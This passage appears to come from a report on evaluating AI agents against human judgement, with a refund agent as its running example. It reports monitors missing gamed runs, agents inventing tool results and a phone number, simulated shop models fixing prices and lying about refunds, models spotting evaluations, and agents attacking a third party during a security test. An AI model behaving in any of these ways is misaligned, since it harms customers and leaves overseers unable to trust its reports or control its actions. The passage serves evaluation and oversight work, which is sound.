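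People can't read 17,000 logs a week, so a language model usually does most of the monitoring. *ImpossibleBench* tested such monitors on tasks designed so that an agent could pass only by gaming them. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the simpler problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some of the missed cases, the agent had given a plausible reason for code that contradicted the task, and the monitor accepted it.

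Confident language seems to be part of the problem. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, cite a study of false claims of completion in which no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In their own system, therefore, language models only label evidence, by majority vote of three, and fixed rules determine the verdict. The system re-runs the benchmark's grader on the saved output, traces each answer to a computation in the log, compares the agent's closing claim with the re-graded result, and repeats the task five times.

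Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on a benchmark of professional tasks survived all four checks. Not all of the other 65 were gamed, since the checks also reject a pass if the agent's results vary between runs or the grader doesn't run offline. Most of the rejections came from checks that don't use a language model, so an agent's explanations are less able to influence the verdict. The system can still miss an invented number that passes through a working program, because it looks like a computed one.

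A drop in detected gaming is therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that outside testers without deep access to the developer's internal systems can't determine before release whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better.

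The refund agent's owner can measure how often her log reader is wrong by giving it a mix of logs from the impossible tickets, where she knows which runs were gamed, and logs of honest work by staff. Suppose the reader flags half of the gamed runs and 2% of the honest ones. If it flags 6% of the agent's ordinary passes, the best estimate of the true rate of gaming is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 8%. With 17,000 passes a week, that is roughly 1,400 gamed tickets. The reader would flag only 1,020 tickets, and about a third of those would be honest work. The estimate holds only if gaming is as easy to spot on ordinary tickets as on the impossible ones.

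## Comparing scores with the judgement of people who use the work

An agent can pass a sound grader without cheating and still produce work that nobody wants to use. For example, it can fix a bug with code so tangled that the project's maintainers send the patch back, or refund the correct amount but leave a note on the ticket that doesn't explain why the shop paid it. An owner can find out how often this happens by showing finished runs to the people who would use the work and asking whether they would accept it.

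### What maintainers would merge

In a study published in March, METR (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of its issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Based on METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

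The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from models. The projects' automatic checks don't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models, since nobody had asked them to write any.

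Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. It also remained when METR counted a patch as accepted if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

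METR is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than scores.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style or a project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Acceptance rose a good deal between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many of its rejected patches were rejected only for poor code quality, whereas its predecessor's had failed the tests. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by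 the maintainers' standards.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for 1 issue. This is weak evidence because the patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, and even in a random sample, 1 case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI audited the benchmark and found many more tests that reject correct work, though it looked only at tasks that a model had often failed.

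The agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and can revise. So METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark, one harness and old issues, and no model released after September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects even tenfold gaps to close fast, because he sees AI capabilities doubling every three to six months. He may well be right about the models, but test scores rise with capability too, so the gap between score and acceptance could persist. The study's trend result is too weak to show whether it will.

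### Is the adjustment fair?

Dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches by chance but never accept bad ones. Let q be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging, and suppose reviewers accept 68% of deserving patches and a share b of the others. Then

acceptance = 0.68q + b(1 − q).

With b = 0, an acceptance rate of 34% gives q = 50%. With b = 10%, it gives q = 0.24/0.58, or about 41%, so the division would overstate the model's q.

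Other features of the study have the opposite effect. The human patches had already been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while the AI patches were first attempts. A maintainer might also recognise a patch that is already in the code, which would raise the baseline and lower every model's adjusted rate. The 68% baseline is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is about seven points, which METR's intervals leave out. With a baseline of 61%, the 34% would become an adjusted rate of 56%, and with a baseline of 75% it would become 45%.

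The adjusted rate is better for comparing a model with human contributors, because the same fussy reviewers judged both. Someone who wants to know how many of the model's patches will be accepted without further argument needs the unadjusted rate, because reviewers will be just as fussy in practice.

### The audit-sample estimate

METR's maintainers reviewed nearly every patch that passed, which few owners would have the resources to do. The web shop can instead have its staff judge an audit sample.

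Suppose the shop tries a new version of its agent on 1,000 tickets, and the grader passes 900. Staff draw 100 of the passes and 50 of the failures at random. They accept a run if they would be content to leave the ticket as the agent left it, and on that test they accept 60 of the passes and 2 of the failures. Weighted by group, as in the earlier correction for grader error, the estimated share of acceptable runs is

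0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 54.4%.

The weights matter. Simply counting acceptances gives 62 out of 150, or 41%, because failures make up a third of the audit but only a tenth of the runs. The standard error is

√(0.9² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.1² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 50) = 0.044,

or 4.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 46% to 63%. The grader's 90% is far outside it.

Staff should give their verdict before seeing the grader's. Some of the tickets they review should be ones that colleagues handled, mixed in without a label, to provide a baseline for the shop. If staff accept 40 of 50 such tickets, the agent's adjusted rate is 54.4/80, or 68%, with a standard error of about seven points. Their reasons for rejecting 40 of the agent's audited passes are as useful as the percentage, because the owner can use them to decide whether to repair the agent or the grader.

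### Dividing a fixed number of audits

At ten minutes each, 150 audits take 25 hours of staff time. The owner can divide them between passes and failures in several ways.

| Division of 150 audits | Passes | Failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 50 | 4.4 points |
| Random draw from all runs, plain average | about 135 | about 15 | 4.1 points |
| In proportion to group size | 135 | 15 | 3.8 points |
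| Neyman allocation | 144 | 6 | 3.8 points |

*Neyman allocation*, a classical result in survey sampling, gives each group a number of audits proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human verdicts. This puts audits where they reduce uncertainty most. Staff nearly always reject the failures, so a few audits are enough for that group.

The first division does worse than sampling runs without regard to the grader's verdict. It makes sense only if the owner also wants to know something else, such as how often the grader rejects good work. She could estimate that roughly by auditing fifty failed runs. With six, she would most likely find no acceptable run and learn very little.

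Neyman allocation needs the standard deviations before the audits, and guessing them from a grader's confidence is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on 19 question-answering systems, where people had already judged whether each of 1,000 answers was supported by its cited evidence. They sorted the answers into ten groups by automatic score and divided 250 human labels among the groups. For one system, guided allocation nearly halved the mean squared error compared with proportional allocation, because people agreed completely about the low-scoring groups and those labels were more useful in other groups. For another system, it raised the error by 72%. The automatic scores in that system's top group were close to 1, so the rule cut the group's share from 25 labels to 5, although people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

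They recommend starting with proportional allocation, which needs no guesses and already gives much of the benefit of having scores. On three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, sampling without regard to the scores gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher.

An owner with many kinds of ticket also has to divide audits among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a policy that learns as it goes which tasks need more human labels. The paper reports that the policy matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks, which would be a small saving for a shop with 150 audits.

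### Prediction-powered inference

The audit-sample estimate works with groups. Many graders give a finer score, such as a probability that the run is acceptable, and an owner may not want to cut it into bands. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human verdicts with many automatic scores of any kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have plenty of machine-learning predictions and few measurements. For an average, the estimate is

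(average grader score over all runs) − (average of grader score minus human verdict, over audited runs).

They call the second part the *rectifier*. It measures how far the grader is off on runs where the truth is known, and subtracts that from the grader's overall average. With n audited runs and N others, a 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / n + variance of its scores / N).

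For large samples, the interval is valid no matter how bad the grader is, although a bad grader makes it wider. The method requires that the audited runs come from the same distribution as the rest and that nobody tuned the grader on them. For averages, it is an old survey-sampling technique called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

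A later version multiplies the grader's score by a weight λ in both places. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and is at least as precise as the human verdicts alone when λ is well chosen. To see what λ does for the refund agent, suppose staff audit 100 tickets drawn from all 1,000, and by chance the sample contains 95 passes instead of the expected 90. Staff accept 57 of the passes and none of the failures.

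- The human verdicts alone give 57%, which is probably too high, because the sample has too many passes.
- With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.90 − (0.95 − 0.57), or 52%. That overcorrects, since a pass is far from a guarantee of acceptable work.
- With λ = 0.6, it is 0.57 + 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.95), or 54%.

The value 0.6 is the acceptance rate of passes (60%) minus that of failures (0%). For a pass-or-fail grader, setting the value to this difference always gives the same answer as weighting the two groups by their true sizes, so the shop gains nothing from the more general method here.

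Even with finer scores, a linear correction can add little to grouping. In the main tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the best possible linear correction reduced mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% after they sorted the runs into ten groups. The correction helped more when the groups were coarser.

The number of audits a grader saves depends on its correlation r with the human verdicts. When automatic scores are plentiful and λ is well chosen, the variance falls by a fraction r². In the shop's example, r is about 0.34, so the grader saves only about 11% of the audits. A grader with a correlation of 0.9 would save 81%.

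### Using one grader in place of another

The shop has a grader that compares the final database with the expected one, but live tickets come without an expected result. The usual substitute is a model judge that reads the conversation. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how good a substitute this is. Two GPT-4.1 models handled 90 airline and retail tasks from τ2-bench, the customer-service test, in 2,160 runs altogether. Four graders scored each run:

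- *native scoring*, the benchmark's own comparison of the final database and required actions with the expected ones
- a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a *write check*, a short program that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

Native scoring passed 53% of the runs and the model judge passed 96%. A company that tested its agent with native scoring and then monitored it with the model judge would see its success rate rise by more than 40 percentage points without any change in the agent. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when it scored them twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%.

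To find out which was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly (task), whether it followed the policy (policy), and whether it changed the database when, and only when, it should have (commitment). They settled their disagreements in a meeting. The percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

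| Grader | Agreement on task | Agreement on policy | Agreement on commitment | Wrongly passed on task | Wrongly failed on task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

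The model judge was hardly better than passing everything. On policy, no grader beat that rule.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. These conversations can end politely, and the judge passed all 11. Im then tried stronger judges and gave them full conversations, because the original judge had seen shortened versions of long ones.

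| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

Adding the policy made no difference to the weaker models and made the strongest one reject most of the good work. The write check caught every forbidden change without using a model, but it detects only whether a change happened. It missed 29 of the 53 commitment errors. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a change that the task called for but got its content or timing wrong.

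The exact rates may not hold in other settings. The study covers two domains and judges from one company, 11 cases is a small number, and Im was one of the two annotators. But the difference between 53% and 96% doesn't depend on the human labels.

An audit sample makes it safe to change graders, because it corrects each one to the same human standard. The number of audits needed depends on the grader. Im's figures imply a squared correlation with the human task labels of about 0.40 for native scoring and 0.01 for the model judge, so native scoring would reduce the number of audits by about 40% and the judge by about 1%. An owner who relied on the judge might as well sample at random and ignore its verdicts. For live refund tickets, the owner could add a write check with very little effort by listing which kinds of request should lead to a payment.

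### When the human judge is the weaker instrument

All these estimates approximate the verdict reviewers would give if they read every run. If the reviewers are wrong, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct their error.

Reviewers often disagree, and they disagree more on some questions than others. Im's annotators initially agreed about the task on 84% of runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69) but about policy on only 65% (0.32). After they met to settle the criteria and judged policy again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was 0.31 because both answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. When two people who have read the same policy can't agree on whether an agent followed it, the policy probably needs rewriting before anyone chooses a grader for it. The shop's owner can check for this by having two staff members separately judge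 the same 50 tickets.

Taste and suspicion also affect whether reviewers accept work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the project's automatic checks. They were less willing when an AI had written the change, for all eight kinds of change in the survey. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The survey measured stated attitudes rather than decisions, and experience may justify some of the caution. But if reviewers score work lower because they know who wrote it, the score partly measures their attitude to the author. METR hid the source of the work from maintainers for this reason, though it admits that they could sometimes have guessed it from the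 style.

Persuasive work that is wrong is harder to deal with, since blinding doesn't help. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that projects had merged. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 met their criterion for a real improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked. The reviewers had accepted claims that could have been checked by timing the code. Similarly, a staff member may approve an agent's handling of a refund because its note is clear and its email courteous, even though the payment bounced the next day. Bank records are better evidence of whether the money arrived. Staff are better at judging whether the note is good enough to work from,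 and only the customer knows if she feels fairly treated.

Reviewers' standards can also drift. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, in which three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet incoming changes. Maintainers of the largest projects worried more about burning out than about the code. An acceptance rate from such a project may partly reflect a model's judgement or a reviewer's fatigue. The shop can detect drift by mixing the same 60 old tickets into every audit, ideally with enough time between audits that nobody remembers them. If staff accept 48 of them in March and 36 in June, they have become stricter, and the owner shouldn't blame the agent for a similar fall in its acceptance rate.

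## Trying the agent in the setting where it will work

Staff can judge an agent's behavior only in the conditions it has met, and a test copy of the shop contains only the conditions that someone built into it. In the copy, the payment service always responds, the tools never change, and no customer has learned from a friend how to get a refund they aren't owed. The owner can make the conditions more realistic gradually, first by breaking things on purpose in the copy and then by letting the agent work on real tickets.

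### Changing the tools in the sandbox

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trained agent depends on its tools staying the same. They built a *sandbox*, a sealed test environment, around an anonymised database of places in Beijing. Most of its 12 tools look up one fact from another, such as a place's coordinates from its name, and answering a question takes one to six steps. They trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 questions. One learned by copying worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), and the other from a reward for correct, properly formatted answers (reinforcement learning). They then changed one feature of the sandbox at a time and tested both versions on 880 new questions.

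The table gives accuracy at the end of training. Where they changed several tools one by one, it gives the average.

| Change | Trained on examples | Trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Results arrive as plain text instead of structured data | 82% | 90% |
| A random code replaces a tool's name | 65% | 86% |
| A tool keeps its name but does something else, and a new tool does its old job | 50% | 69% |
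| A tool returns an error, and the message names a replacement | 57% | 89% |
| A tool returns an error, and the agent must find the replacement | 55% | 68% |
| A tool returns nothing, without any error | 55% | 63% |
| The lookups work only in the reverse order | 40% | 44% |
| The map questions become questions about medical facilities | 59% | 88% |

Many of the questions don't need the changed tool, so the failure rate on those that do was higher than the overall rate. The reward-trained agent did well when the error message gave the next step. Without that help it lost more than 20 points, and neither version could handle lookups in the reverse of the order it had learned.

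The most worrying result for a shop came from tests in which a tool failed and nothing could replace it. The right response was to say that the question had no answer. The agent trained on examples did so in 0.2% of cases. In one run, the distance tool was unavailable and the agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres, as if the tool had worked. The reward-trained agent usually noticed the failure but often answered anyway. In one run, it noted that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. A refund agent that did this would tell a customer that her money was on its way after the refund tool had failed.

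Lv and colleagues blame the training, in which every question had an answer. When they altered 30% of the worked examples to include failures, corrections and renamed tools, the agent declined 99.6% of the impossible questions. It also kept most of its accuracy when tools changed, so it had not learned to decline everything.

The size of these drops may differ for other agents. The study used one model with 7 billion parameters and trained it heavily on a narrow set of simple questions. A larger, more general model may adapt better. But the sandbox's artificial replies do not seem to cause the pattern. Lv and colleagues saw similar failures when they replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both versions.

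The shop's owner can easily run the same kind of test, though only for changes she thinks of. In her copy of the shop, she can make the refund tool return an error, return nothing, or treat amounts as cents instead of dollars. After the last change, an agent that hasn't read the tool's new description may enter "60" for a $60 refund and pay the customer 60 cents.

### Open-world evaluation

An *open-world evaluation* tests an agent on a few long, real tasks, usually in a live setting, and the evaluators mostly read what it did instead of computing a score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, gave this name to a kind of test that had spread over the previous year. They describe it along five dimensions:

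- openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms
- complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks
- number of tasks: whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely
- human intervention: whether people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test
- method of evaluation: whether the verdict rests mainly on the logs.

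No single dimension determines whether an experiment counts. They count one in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, although it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by close reading. They do not count Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in Firefox, because its main purpose was to fix the flaws, not to learn what the agents could do.

Kapoor and colleagues argue for such tests because benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. A benchmark can overstate it because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because test questions leak into training data. Benchmarks also leave out the vague requests and odd interruptions of real work. A benchmark can understate ability when an agent fails because it met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, or because a site limited its requests.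 Benchmarks also run hundreds of tasks, so each gets a small budget. The C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on each of several hundred tasks. Kapoor and colleagues add that as sandboxes become more elaborate, using the real setting may even be cheaper than imitating it.

These tests have serious weaknesses. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 5%. Differences between runs of the same agent can exceed differences between agents, so these tests can't rank models. Repeating the task a year later isn't a fair comparison, because the agent may find a description of the earlier attempt online. Judging the work takes experts, and even they will miss things in a log of hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

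Help from people also makes it harder to judge what counts as an agent's success. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both gamed the metric when left alone. One succeeded with guidance from the researchers, but it is hard to say how much of that success was due to the agent.

Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they mainly want early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions. The shop's owner wants to know what her agent will do on an ordinary day with nobody watching it. She can use their close reading and live setting, but she has to count it as a failure when staff rescue the agent.

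### An app for Apple's App Store

For their own first case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published. They were more interested in the certificates, forms and reviews that follow the programming than in the programming itself. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts at Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of work and $50. The team did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed the faults they found in the set-up.

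In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had decided, because the set-up woke the agent every five minutes. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

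A sandbox that returned Apple's decision immediately would have hidden about 97% of the cost. The refund agent could have the same problem. Waiting costs $3 an hour, so its budget of $0.40 a ticket covers eight minutes, but a bank confirmation takes about three days. The shop's software should therefore end the run rather than wait, and start a new one when the bank replies.

People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions were needed because of Apple's rules, such as a block on automated clicks in security dialogs, or because OpenClaw crashed. Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. Only one intervention was avoidable. The agent could not find login details that the team had already given it, and after asking for help it found a stored access key and carried on.

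The agent met the team's main criterion, publication, but the logs and the app revealed problems. On Apple's form, the agent entered a telephone number it had invented from a range reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help when it lacked the login details. The team discovered this only by reading the logs. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its screenshots in the store have visible formatting errors. Apple still approved the app, so an evaluator who used approval as the grader would have recorded a clean success.

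The team had told the agent that they would judge it by how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. A refund agent that loses a point for every handover has the same reason to make up a missing fact. This was a single run, though, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so it doesn't show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection.

### One job, simulated and real

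Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that researchers have given agents both in simulation and in the real world. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench*, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the current version gives the model $500 and a simulated year, and scores it only on its final bank balance. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

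To see how the simulated results would carry over, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system, while Andon Labs staff filled the fridge. The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, gave discounts to customers who argued, and for a time told people to pay into an account it had made up.

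Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and a refund gives up the whole price instead of part of it. Tracking only discounts would have shown a large improvement and missed the rise in refunds.

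The customers found other weaknesses. One employee nearly got both agents to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 American law forbids. Another reported shoplifting, and the agent tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic says that profits also benefited because its staff grew tired of haggling, so it let Wall Street Journal reporters run the same tests. They found new ways to get goods for free. Kapoor and colleagues mention a third phase, in which an agent called Luna has a three-year lease on a shop and must hire its employees.

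In the simulation, the problem with refunds was the opposite, because the model avoided paying them. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., the model fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer $3.50 and then decided not to pay. The unofficial site Claude World adds that the model listed refund avoidance among its successes in its end-of-year notes, with savings of hundreds of dollars. Those savings were too small to explain its lead over Gemini, but every unpaid refund raised its score.

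Conduct has varied among later models. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, no longer lied about refunds, and earned less. Better conduct may not be why it earned less, because at its highest effort setting the model had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive negotiation, and price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a different business simulation.

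In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and says it set the record in a competition between models. According to TechFeed, however, Opus 5 set the record while running alone, and the misconduct occurred in a competitive version, where it came second with about $7,000. It is therefore unclear whether ignoring complaints contributed to the record.

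The simulation predicted the general trend correctly, since newer models made more money in both settings, although the real shops had also gained better tools. It revealed little about how agents would handle customers who lie, joke and try again the next day, or laws that nobody had written into it. It was also misleading about refunds, because the simulated agents kept money they owed, while the real ones gave too much away.

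The comparison is loose because the real shops used older models, and their customers could argue with the agent and complain to its owners. In a simulation scored only on the bank balance, keeping a customer's $3.50 carries no penalty unless someone has programmed one. The refund agent will be under both kinds of pressure, so its owner should count unjustified payments and unpaid debts separately. If the agent makes 100 unjustified refunds of $40 in a week and withholds 100 refunds of the same size that the shop owes, its total payout will still match the amount owed.

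### A staged trial for the refund agent

Even a closed test can affect outsiders. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score well in a security evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on real third parties in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. An agent may be able to cross a boundary that exists only in the specification, so the shop's test copy should contain no working payment keys and no connection to a mail server.

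Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs, monitoring while the agent works, and a record of when, why and how people intervened. The owner can build these into a three-stage trial. The thresholds here are invented, and she should set her own before each stage begins, while she has no result to defend.

| Stage | What reaches customers | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed tickets: 300 ordinary ones and 300 in which a tool fails or changes | Nothing | Staff accept at least as large a share of the agent's ordinary tickets as of their colleagues'; on the other 300, the agent never breaks a limit or claims a payment that did not happen |
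| Drafts: the agent proposes a refund and an email for 1,000 new tickets | Only what staff approve | Staff find no serious error in the 1,000 drafts and catch at least 45 of 50 faulty drafts that the owner has planted |
| Live share: the agent handles a random 5% of tickets alone for four weeks | Everything the agent does | Disputed payments are less than one percentage point more common than on other tickets, allowing for chance; no limit broken; lower cost per ticket, including staff time |

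The replay stage should stop a poor agent before any customer meets it. For example, it would stop the version whose work staff accepted on about 54% of tickets, compared with 80% for their colleagues' work. If an agent has no failures on 300 tickets with faulty tools, its true failure rate on such tickets is probably below 1%. Replay can't test conversation, because an old ticket contains the customer's reply to a staff member's email, and nobody knows how she would have replied to the agent's.

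When the agent writes drafts, it works with new tickets and live records, but a person approves each draft before the customer sees it. Anthropic kept a similar check on its shopkeeper agent, which could not pay for stock itself and had to ask a person. Using a second model to approve the drafts would be cheaper, but it might miss the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's chief-executive agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused.

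Staff who approve hundreds of good drafts may stop reading them, so the trial includes planted faulty ones. The software should discard a planted draft even if somebody approves it. If staff catch nine in ten of the planted drafts and find no serious error among the 1,000 genuine ones, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 0.33%. Reviewing all 1,050 drafts, including the 50 planted ones, takes 35 hours at two minutes each.

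This stage can also reveal whether the agent behaves differently in tests. Kapoor and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. They told their agent about the evaluation, reasoning that an agent can't fake the ability to publish an app. That reasoning doesn't apply to honesty, because an agent may be honest only when it expects scrutiny. If the refund agent proposes unjustified payments on 2% of replayed tickets and 6% of new ones, the owner should distrust the replays, whatever caused the difference.

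The live share is small because the drafts leave the serious-error rate uncertain. A rate of 0.33% would mean about three serious errors a week on 1,000 tickets, but 66 a week on all 20,000. The owner can also limit the damage by cutting the refund tool's weekly ceiling in proportion, from $500,000 to $25,000. A monitoring program should also be able to pause the agent's email. In AI Village, a long-running public experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited messages.

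The agent gets a random 5% of live tickets, so its results can be compared fairly with those for the other 95%, which stay with whoever handles them now. Over four weeks, the agent closes or hands over 4,000 tickets, and the other group has 76,000. If about 2% of tickets in each group end in a disputed payment, the owner will know the difference between the groups to within about 0.45 percentage points. She has to wait another 30 days before counting, because some disputes come in late. If she changes the model, the harness or a tool in the meantime, the agent goes back to replayed tickets.

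If the agent handles only 5% of tickets for four weeks, dishonest customers may not have enough time to find out which claims it will accept. The owner should therefore raise the agent's share of tickets in steps, perhaps to 20% and then 50%, and apply the same condition each time.

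## Following the metric and the outcome after deployment

As the refund agent takes over more of the shop's tickets, the shop's owner will start to use the weekly score to guide it, because the results she cares about, such as repeat orders, take months to arrive. The score is a *surrogate*, a measure that is available earlier or is easier to obtain, used in place of an outcome that comes later or is harder to measure. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, and some of those surrogates have failed badly.

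### Blood pressure and irregular heartbeats

Blood pressure has proved a reliable surrogate. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering it brings no immediate benefit to the patient, but that trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. A company with a new blood-pressure drug therefore only had to show that it lowered blood pressure.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack looked like a similar case. Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned each one to a drug or a placebo. They therefore knew that the drugs improved the metric in these patients.

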